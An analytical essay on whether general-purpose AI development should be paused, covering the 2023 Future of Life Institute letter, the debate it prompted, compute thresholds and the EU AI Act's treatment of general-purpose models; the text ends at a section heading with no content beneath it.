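# Whether general-purpose capabilities can justify pausing AI development

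## What a pause on general-purpose AI would mean

A pause, or moratorium, on AI development is a halt to some defined part of the work, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners, legislators and AI companies have proposed many such halts and put a few into effect. Most of the proposals cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that perform a wide range of tasks competently. They exclude specialised AI, which is built for one task or a few closely related ones.

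A moratorium aimed at generality raises two questions. The first is whether generality is a sensible target, since rules normally forbid something harmful, and the ability to do many things is not, on its face, a harm. The second is whether gradual growth in ability weakens the case for stopping, strengthens it, or only changes its form. Growth is gradual when each new generation of models improves on the last roughly in line with the earlier trend. It is abrupt when ability jumps far beyond that trend, which is called a discontinuity.

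### General-purpose and specialised AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, is the usual reference for the distinction between general-purpose and narrow AI. It defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform, and narrow AI as designed for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". One of its examples of narrow AI is a chess program. ChatGPT is general-purpose because the same system can draft a letter, correct computer code and summarise a scientific paper. That system combines one or more trained models with a chat interface, filters and web access. A rule can apply to the model or to the system around it.

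The boundary is less firm than these two examples suggest. Bengio and colleagues also count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Yet few people would put it in the same class as ChatGPT, and the report's own glossary describes AI tools trained on biological data as "specialised". A developer can also turn a general model into a specialised product, for example by training it further on X-ray images. Generality is a matter of degree, so any rule that relies on it has to set a threshold.

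Generality is also different from level of ability. A chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else, while a small chatbot will attempt any subject but handles most of them badly. Even the strongest general systems are uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that, at the start of 2026, leading systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

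Proposals for a pause rarely use generality as the only criterion. In *Mitigating pause failures*, the campaign group PauseAI proposes banning "only the largest, general models". Other proposals target frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

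### What a rule can stop, and for how long

"Stopping AI" can mean halting any of four activities: training, release, particular uses, or research. A halt on training, the process in which a model learns from data, prevents a new model from being created. Training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A halt on release lets the developer finish the model and use it in-house, but keeps it from the public. It has to come before the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall a file that others have downloaded. A ban on a particular use, such as ranking job applicants, leaves the model available for other uses. A halt on research stops work on the methods behind later models. It looks the hardest to police, since much research needs only a few people and modest computers.

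Actual proposals are narrower than the slogan "pause AI" suggests. David Manheim's 2023 essay *What's in a Pause?*, written for an online debate on the subject, describes a moratorium that would leave existing systems in use. Academics could keep studying them, and safety research could continue as long as it did not involve building dangerous systems.

Halts also differ in how they end. A fixed-term pause ends on a set date, while a ban has no planned end. A conditional halt ties its start, its end, or both to a stated event. Manheim's moratorium is conditional in this sense. It is indefinite, but its rules relax for each kind of system once experts agree that it is safe. PauseAI would let development resume once it becomes possible to build provably safe AI. If that never becomes possible, the halt would in effect be a ban. Conditions can also govern the start. Under what Bengio and colleagues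 call "if-then commitments", a developer promises to take specified measures once a model reaches a stated level of ability. In a slowdown, or pacing, development continues at a deliberately limited rate.

### What would justify a pause

Arguments for and against a pause nearly all fill in the same inequality. A pause is worth having if

*expected harm avoided + value of the time gained > benefits delayed + cost of side effects.*

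A pause on general-purpose AI would prevent the harm that the halted systems would have done in the meantime. Whether it also reduces harm after work resumes depends on how people use the time. Safety research, better security and new laws can all reduce that later harm, but if people leave the time unused, the pause only postpones it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the fullest attempt to quantify the tradeoff between launching superintelligence and delaying it. It compares humanity to a heart patient considering an operation that may kill them at once, when the disease will kill them if untreated. In the simplest version of the model, people have on average 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, but launching it carries a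 probability *x* of killing everyone. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

The figure depends largely on the assumptions. If medicine gave people only 20 extra years, a case Bostrom also considers, the condition would become (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the tolerable risk would drop to 33%. The calculation counts only people now alive, as Bostrom says, so anyone who gives weight to future generations will tolerate less risk. It also treats a 97% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second, which is a reason to distrust the calculation as a guide to the first.

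A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of pausing and launching later. When Bostrom adds time to the model, so that safety work steadily lowers the risk, the best delay depends on how fast that work goes. A short wait is enough if it goes very fast, and waiting achieves little if it goes very slowly. The best delays are longest when the pace is in between, and most of those are under ten years.

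Bostrom finds that a pause tends to be most valuable after a dangerous system exists but before its makers deploy it, because researchers can then study the system itself. That favours halting release over halting training, but only if the developer can keep the finished system secure. People who fear theft, or a system that escapes control in the laboratory, will reject that assumption. Another finding is that a policy tied to test results does better than any fixed delay, since it permits a quick launch when tests go well and a longer wait when they go badly. Such a policy works only if the people in charge act on the test results.

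Bostrom lists more than a dozen possible side effects of a pause. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Enforcement may require an oppressive system of control. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, leaving a compute overhang, which is unused computing power that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Some side effects could be good, such as more money for safety research.

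Pausing a general-purpose model would prevent more kinds of harm than pausing a specialised one, but it would also give up more kinds of benefit. A pause on a specialised tool for designing toxins gives up one kind of benefit to prevent one kind of harm, whereas a pause on a general model withholds help from doctors, programmers and teachers as well as hackers. Breadth alone therefore does not settle whether the harms prevented outweigh the benefits lost. Some writers argue that generality does more than add harms together, and that it is dangerous in its own right when combined with other properties.

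Nobody can estimate the four terms with confidence, so the argument depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Opponents of a pause commonly argue that because societies do not halt most new technologies, advocates must show that the benefits of a pause far outweigh its drawbacks. Many supporters start from the precautionary principle, which reverses the burden of proof. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, gives the example of a factory planned near a fragile landscape. Regulators once had to show that the factory posed a real danger before they could restrict it, but under the principle the company has to answer for the risk. Manheim rejects both starting points, arguing that allowing unrestricted development is as much a decision as forbidding it, and that any decision "needs to be justified, not excused".

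Whether a pause ever begins or ends can depend on who bears the burden of proof. If developers bear all of it, a pause may never end, because no one knows what a proof of safety for a general model would look like. A pause may never begin if the burden falls wholly on critics, since convincing evidence of danger could arrive together with the harm. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Dividing the burden seems more workable. Critics would have to show that a type of system is credibly dangerous, and a developer would then have to show that its own system is safe enough to proceed.

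### Three tests for a target

A well-justified pause can still have a bad target. Three tests help identify a bad target, and a proposal may pass one test but fail another.

- **Definition:** can a regulator or a company identify the target? A ban on "AI that is too clever" fails, because no two inspectors would pick out the same models.
- **Fit:** does the target match the source of the harm? A halt on large chatbots fails if the danger comes from a specialised chemistry model.
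- **Durability:** does the line hold as technology changes? A fixed limit on the size of training runs fails if next year's methods get the same ability out of a smaller run.

Manheim argued that AI was already an emergency, partly by citing MegaSyn, a specialised molecule-generating model that researchers had repurposed to design chemical weapons. A reader objected that a pause on frontier language models would have done nothing about MegaSyn.

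### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

Many rules set thresholds for training compute instead of defining ability or generality. Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At that rate, about 53,000 chips would take a week to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

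Compute works very well for defining what a pause covers. Developers know roughly how much compute a large training run will use before they begin, while ability can be tested only once there is a model to test. A cloud company can check the compute figure from its own records without seeing the model's design or data. A compute limit also discourages evasion, because with a given method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the limit will generally end up with a weaker model.

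Training compute tracks general capability only loosely. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute goes with lower loss (fewer errors in predicting data), lower loss with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. The number of operations also doesn't measure breadth, so it indicates generality only to the extent that developers spend their largest budgets on general models. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter that selects models for closer inspection. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) states more bluntly that compute should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead.

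A pause triggered by compute would stop some harmless models too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still defends the idea, because tests of dangerous abilities cannot catch kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for. That argument is persuasive if the unknown dangers matter most. Compute is also an objective measure and available early, and the paper proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using ability tests to calibrate it.

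The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it would soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it would take about 17 months for ordinary progress to cross a threshold set at ten times today's largest run. Better methods also let smaller runs reach the same ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several such methods, including distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, and fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data and typically takes less than 1% of the original run's compute.

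Capability also depends increasingly on what happens after training. A finished model does better when it has more computing power for each answer, or tools and memory. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveys the European, American and British compute regimes and finds that they all count the compute used to train a model and not the compute used to run it. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, though it remains useful for a first screening. Heim and Koessler had expected the link to weaken slowly. They saw reasons to lower a threshold, as better methods let smaller training runs produce dangerous capabilities, and to raise it, as experience shows that some models above it are harmless. A moratorium defined by a number of training operations would need someone with the authority to raise or lower that number.

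## The 2023 call to pause systems more powerful than GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, was the first widely noticed call for a halt to frontier AI. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest language model, about a week earlier.

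The request covered only training. Companies could keep selling the systems they had already released, and the institute wanted researchers to keep making those systems safer and more accurate. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would affect only "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all of them, though the institute did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the companies could not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

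During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help governments set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and assign liability for harm. The institute's staff admitted that this work would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would help build the political will to do it. The institute therefore treated six months as a minimum and set no upper limit.

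More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 31,810. The signatories included Elon Musk; Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*; and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI.

### Power without a measure

The institute called for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not say how to measure power. Any good chess program is more powerful than GPT-4 at chess. A new chatbot might write better code than GPT-4 but translate less well, and nobody could tell from the letter whether its developer should have stopped. The institute included generality in its reasons for the pause, since it was alarmed that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", but left it out of the request itself.

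The institute's staff answered this objection in their FAQ by saying that training compute was a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but they named no figure. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute either. One reader commenting on Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against a pause, put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The target as the institute wrote it fails the test of definition, though it would pass with an agreed figure of that kind.

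The proposed pause addressed some of the feared harms better than others. The institute asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace humans. GPT-4 could already write propaganda, and the pause would have left it on the market. Replacing humans would take later and more general systems, which the pause would have covered. The FAQ also cites the MegaSyn case, which a pause on GPT-4's successors would not have affected.

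The institute's examples of technologies that society had paused were also specialised: human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research (which gives organisms such as viruses new abilities) and eugenics. Each is a particular practice that people found objectionable, so none is a precedent for halting a technology because it could do too many things.

The GPT-4 threshold did not need to last long for a six-month pause. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, the largest training runs grow by a factor of about 2.2 in half a year. At that rate, if governments had kept the threshold for three years, they would have ended up holding back runs about 125 times the size of GPT-4's. Better methods would also have weakened the threshold.

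### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. They admit that the sample was very small and biased. It can show what some expert signatories were thinking, but not how common each view was among the thousands who signed.

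Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. They signed to give companies an excuse for caution, to hurry regulators, or to get the public's attention. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes the letter warns of, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of it.

All the interviewees were concerned about the speed of AI development. Nearly as many were concerned that even the developers cannot explain how the largest models reach their outputs, and Struckman and Kupiec trace nearly all the other fears to this opacity. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Others feared misinformation, fraud with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, or the growing power of a few companies. Very few mentioned the environment.

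Little of this concerns generality. The worry about lost jobs comes closest, because a system that writes, draws and programs threatens many occupations at once. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, also disliked the idea of the entire world using one AI shaped by a few engineers, which is a worry about a system with very wide use. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, suggested limiting the size of models trained for certain domains as a possible remedy.

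Three signatories favoured measures closer to a halt on release than to the halt on training that the letter proposed. Rosman thought the largest models did not need to be open to the public. Phillip Isola of MIT would have been more comfortable if development took place only in research settings, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of machine learning, wanted strong rules for industry that left research alone. James Koppel, a software researcher, did support halting training. He thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that even a 1% chance of human extinction was too high. The signatures are good evidence that many experts disliked the pace of AI development, but rather weak evidence that they thought GPT-4 was the right threshold for a pause.

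### The debate of September 2023

Six months after the letter, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. The participants agreed that AI was dangerous but on little else. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), a summary of the debate, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might not have stopped anything. Once it ended, everyone would be roughly where they had started, except that there might be a compute overhang and those who paused might have fallen behind competitors who had carried on.

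### Alignment research without new models

Belrose, who led research at the AI group EleutherAI on how models work internally, argued that a pause would harm alignment research, which it was supposed to help. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Researchers try a method on a model, see how the model misbehaves, and correct the method. Under a pause they could experiment only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose considered fairly well aligned already. As evidence, Belrose cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general model to study and produced mostly theory, much of which Belrose judged useless or misleading.

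Readers disputed both parts of this argument. One estimated that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments. Another pointed out that progress before 2020 was slow partly because very few people worked on the problem. Alexander had asked a handful of alignment researchers, who replied that they "still have their hands full with GPT-4". A pause would also delay new models, so safety research would not fall further behind them. Belrose conceded that the field would not return to pure theory, but expected the research to get considerably worse without new models to learn from.

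The replies are convincing for a six-month pause, since nobody showed that researchers would run out of things to learn from GPT-4 in that time. Belrose's argument is stronger against a ten-year pause, because some dangers may appear only in more capable models, and researchers can't run experiments on models that don't exist. That is a reason to pause late, much as Bostrom's model suggests. Some participants therefore wanted to save the six months for the point just before AI became dangerous, though they admitted that people might not recognise that point before it passed. Companies later tried to solve this problem by tying pauses to test results.

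### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose's other main argument was that if only some countries paused, AI work would continue at a somewhat slower pace, with less careful people doing more of it. Illegal laboratories in those countries could rent computers abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs, perhaps remote ones, with developers in other countries. Governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead.

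The institute's staff had already answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but that answer doesn't cover a longer pause. Heninger (2023), in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, argues more broadly that innovation usually happens in a few places that are hard to build, and that when regulation crushes one of them, the work tends to stop instead of moving. Russia and China relaxed their rules to approve Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research had stayed in the West. Heninger admits that AI is easier to copy and to work on remotely than most technologies. But training a leading model takes expensive hardware, and only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the hardware supply chain.

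How much work would move elsewhere also depends on where the limit is set. A reader of Belrose's essay supposed that truly powerful AI would need a training run of 10³⁰ operations. A ceiling of 10²³, well below GPT-4, would be easy to evade and would let other countries pull ahead, but one of 10²⁸ would avoid most of those problems and still delay powerful AI. The reader suggested starting at about 10²⁶ and doubling the limit every year.

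Someone else pointed out that a developer could get around this plan's limit on training runs by training a hundred specialised models with 10²⁸ operations each and linking them into one general system. The total would come to 10³⁰ operations, but no single run would exceed the limit. One suggested fix was to cap how many runs near the limit each developer could make in a year, with full audits to catch shell companies.

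The displacement argument is a good one against a halt by a single company or country. Manheim accepted it in *What's in a Pause?*, warning that a unilateral halt would favour the least responsible developers. The argument is weaker against an agreement among all the countries that could train such models. Belrose thought such an agreement unlikely because each country would gain so much by staying out. Alexander replied that this is no reason to avoid negotiating, since a government can wait to sign until enough others have agreed.

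### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, feared that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. His examples included bans on above-ground nuclear tests and on some kinds of genetic engineering, which began as temporary moratoria. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power for three months, and it eventually abandoned nuclear power altogether.

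In the 1970s scientists halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming most of them. The institute's staff offered this as a model for their own pause. But the scientists at Asilomar could set precautions for each kind of experiment. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, so a pause that ends only when models are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is more likely to last a long time.

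Barnett also argued that maintaining a ban for many decades would take something like a worldwide police state, because training keeps getting cheaper and an ordinary computer might eventually be enough. Heninger offers nuclear power as a counterexample. American regulators made new plants uneconomical for about 45 years, which seems to have held back research around the world, yet the rest of the economy kept growing and no police state emerged. In response to a similar comparison, Barnett told Alexander that restrictions on housing work even if some places ignore them, but a ban on AI fails if a single country, such as Switzerland, allows the training.

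Heninger's example weakens the claim that a lasting ban needs tyranny, at least for the half-century or so that his cases cover, but it also supports the claim that restrictions can outlive their original purpose. Anyone who expects a ban to be easy to maintain has more reason to write down in advance what would end it.

### Manheim's reply

Manheim's main reply to the critics was that serious supporters did not back the proposal they were attacking. He rejected the six-month pause himself. He thought a voluntary pause was neither necessary for building oversight of AI nor enough to reduce the risk. Companies might claim to pause while continuing their work and only slightly delaying releases. He wanted countries to immediately pass laws banning the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed it. Countries would also monitor models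 larger than GPT-3, and smaller models in fields with a high risk of misuse.

Barnett was unpersuaded. He said that tens of thousands of people had signed a letter asking for a pause, and others were calling for an indefinite one, so it was reasonable to take their words at face value. He was right that the letter asked for a stop, which was to last six months, and the signatories' private doubts do not change what they signed. Manheim's scheme differs from the letter because it would let alignment researchers keep getting stronger models if reviewers approved them, and it would bind countries jointly instead of relying on the most careful companies to stop first. Barnett's objection would still apply, because the scheme would amount to a ban if the reviewers could never be satisfied.

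Manheim's version also uses GPT-4 as the threshold, replacing "more powerful" with "larger". Size is easier to measure than power, but it doesn't predict danger any better. Manheim added a body that could examine and rule on each model, so scrutiny would begin with models larger than GPT-4.

Afterwards Manheim wrote that the participants disagreed mostly about predictions and hardly at all about values. Those who expected alignment to be easy opposed a pause, and most of those who expected it to be hard were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. He also came to think that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued, and to mostly agree with Barnett that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade.

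### After the six months

No laboratory paused, and developers went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4. When the six months ended, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work was "still charging ahead", though the argument over the letter had deepened public unease about AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom" among them.

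The companies' refusal is weak evidence about whether a pause was wise. The institute's letter described an "out-of-control race", which is a reason to expect that nobody would stop voluntarily. The refusal does count against the first half of the institute's plan, in which competitors would agree among themselves to pause. Governments never tried the second half, a moratorium that they would impose.

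Later models are better evidence about the choice of GPT-4 as the threshold than about the value of a pause. Developers passed GPT-4's level many times without the loss of control that the institute feared, so GPT-4 was not the last model before a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later judged that a pause had made little sense in 2023. But the institute had claimed that developers were building systems faster than anyone was learning to control them. It had never predicted disaster from the very next model, and it argued that six months of joint work would help. Nobody did that work under a pause, so events since 2023 cannot show whether it would have helped.

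*AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that in 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute now defined its target by a level of ability instead of by comparison with GPT-4, and this time it stated what would end the ban.

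## The EU AI Act: banned uses and regulated general-purpose models

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) had to be more specific about which models it covered, because it gives the makers of general-purpose models duties that other developers do not have. Although the Act does not pause development, it is a good test of whether a law can define which models are general-purpose.

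Article 5 of the Act bans particular uses of AI, regardless of the kind of model involved. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models but does not ban any of them for being general. It imposes duties on their providers, with heavier duties for models presumed to pose "systemic risk" because of the compute used to train them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office.

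### The banned uses

As first adopted, Article 5 banned eight practices:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques that lead them into harmful decisions
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in a harmful way
- social scoring, in which a rating of people's conduct or character leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting from a personal profile alone that someone will commit a crime
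- building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions such as a search for a missing person.

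All but the last of these bans cover selling a system for the purpose as well as using it. The bans apply regardless of how general the system is. A specialised face-recognition program and a general chatbot are both legal under Article 5 unless somebody builds, sells or uses them for something on the list.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, added two more bans, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on those that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The legislators wrote in their explanatory notes that the bans "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images.

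A developer breaks the new rules by selling a system intended for such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as output filters or training to refuse. A "nudification" app falls under the first condition. A general image generator can only fall under the second, so its maker can comply by adding safeguards. For a general system, a ban on a use therefore becomes a duty to prevent that use, and the system can stay on sale.

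### Putting generality into a definition

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the developer sells the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion became important in 2026.

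Those words alone are not enough to classify models, because they leave open how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it cannot draw up a list of tasks, and offers an "indicative criterion" instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text.

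The compute figure is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on a large amount of data. Legislators had named that size in the Act's preamble as a sign of generality. The Commission included the condition about output because it thinks language, which a model can use to communicate, store knowledge and reason, opens up more tasks than any other kind of output.

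The AI Office first proposed a figure ten times lower, 10²² operations, and considered benchmarks of ability "too immature" to classify models, according to a legal briefing, *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission raised the figure because several of the small models it had used as examples were academic research projects, which it did not think the law should cover. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns who should have to do the paperwork and has little to do with how general those models were.

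The criterion gives only an initial classification. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and an exceptionally versatile model can still count as general-purpose without meeting it. The guidelines also do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### A large transcriber and a small chatbot

Suppose that one company trains a model on 10²⁴ operations to turn speech into text, and another trains a small language model to write about any subject. The transcriber is one of the Commission's own examples. The annex to the guidelines has a suitable language model for the comparison, with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. A common approximation gives its training compute:

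*C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (1.54 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations.*

The transcriber used about six times as much. Both models are above 10²³ and produce text, so both meet the criterion that indicates a general-purpose model. But the law's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't cover the transcriber, because transcribing is all it does well. The chapter does apply to the small language model if its developer trained it on a broad range of internet text, as is usual, because the model will then handle many different tasks.

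The European Commission applies the same reasoning to models that only read text aloud, write songs or repair damaged pictures. A model that plays chess or predicts the weather does not even meet the criterion, however much compute its training used, because it does not generate language, or pictures or video from text.

The compute threshold sorts models less reliably when they fall close to it. The annex also lists a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train, just under the threshold, and one with only 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³, just over it, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much data. A threshold of one billion parameters would reverse the two classifications. Officials have to judge such cases by the breadth of each model's capabilities.

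A company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model to one task takes on the duties of a provider (the law's term for the responsible developer) only if it changes the model substantially. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change is substantial if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Few adaptations come close to that, so the original developer usually remains responsible for the model, while the adapter is responsible for the finished product.

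The Act therefore defines general-purpose models well enough for its purpose in ordinary cases. If a transcription model were wrongly classified as general-purpose, its maker would have to produce some documents and dispute the classification with the AI Office. Under a moratorium, the same mistake would stop a harmless product, and the opposite mistake would let a general-purpose model through. But hardly anyone wants to pause models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, so the Act's higher threshold is the more useful precedent.

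### Systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations

The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The Commission can also classify a model this way regardless of how much compute its training used.

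Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The developer must estimate the compute before the main training run starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating non-public synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes the compute used to train a larger model from which the developer distills a new one, so the distilled model can inherit much of the larger model's ability and still fall below the threshold.

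A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it must prove that its model, exceptionally, lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. Its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. For example, a company that trained a mediocre chatbot on poor data using 2 × 10²⁵ operations could submit benchmark scores and details of the model's design and data. If training is not finished, a provider could submit forecast scores instead.

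At this stage, a highly capable model belongs in the class even if it has safeguards such as excellent filters, which count only towards the duty to reduce risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the company's case. They end if the Commission agrees with the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

This procedure uses compute as the ground for suspicion and divides the burden of proof much as the first section suggested. It would be harder to use for a pause, because a developer forbidden to train a model could offer only forecasts about it, not test results.

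The standard can also change over time, because the European Commission does not read "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability and can revise the 10²⁵ figure as technology develops. That helps the standard last, but it also means that equally capable models can be treated differently. GPT-4 was above the threshold by the estimate quoted earlier. A new model of the same ability would now be far behind the leaders, so its maker would have a good case for keeping it out of the class, although it would be no safer than GPT-4 was in 2023. If the standard were used to trigger a pause, it would always apply to whoever was ahead, even if the leading model were harmless. A moratorium needs a danger threshold that stays the same until someone has a reason to change it.

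### Why the law bans uses and supervises models

When legislators ban social scoring, they can name the people it hurts and describe how. They can also see what society gives up, a single practice that most of them consider worthless or harmful. In a case like this, the terms of the inequality in the first section are easy to estimate.

They have no such list for a general model, because even its developer does not know what most customers will do with it, and banning the model would stop the good uses along with the bad. The Act's basic duties follow from this. Other companies that build products on general models need to know what a model can do before they can make those products safe or meet their own obligations.

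The argument is strong against banning every model above 10²³ operations. It is weaker against halting a handful of the most capable ones, because the Act already classifies those separately on the ground that their abilities bring special risks. The law also allows the Commission to stop a single model. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This amounts to a conditional halt on release, which officials would have to justify with evidence about that model. The Act provides no equivalent power to halt a whole class of models before anyone has found fault with them.

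### What applies in December 2026

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, under strict conditions. The amendment that added the two bans also postponed the rules on high-risk uses, because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
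|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Bans on generating intimate images without consent and child abuse material | Added by the amendment of July 2026 | Part of Article 5 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
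| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

Because of the delay, general-purpose models are under active supervision while many of the rules on specialised uses do not yet apply, although critics have complained that the Act burdens specialised systems more than general ones.

Since August the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safety measures and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small number for judging whether the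 world's most capable models are safe.

### Harm before anything is on sale

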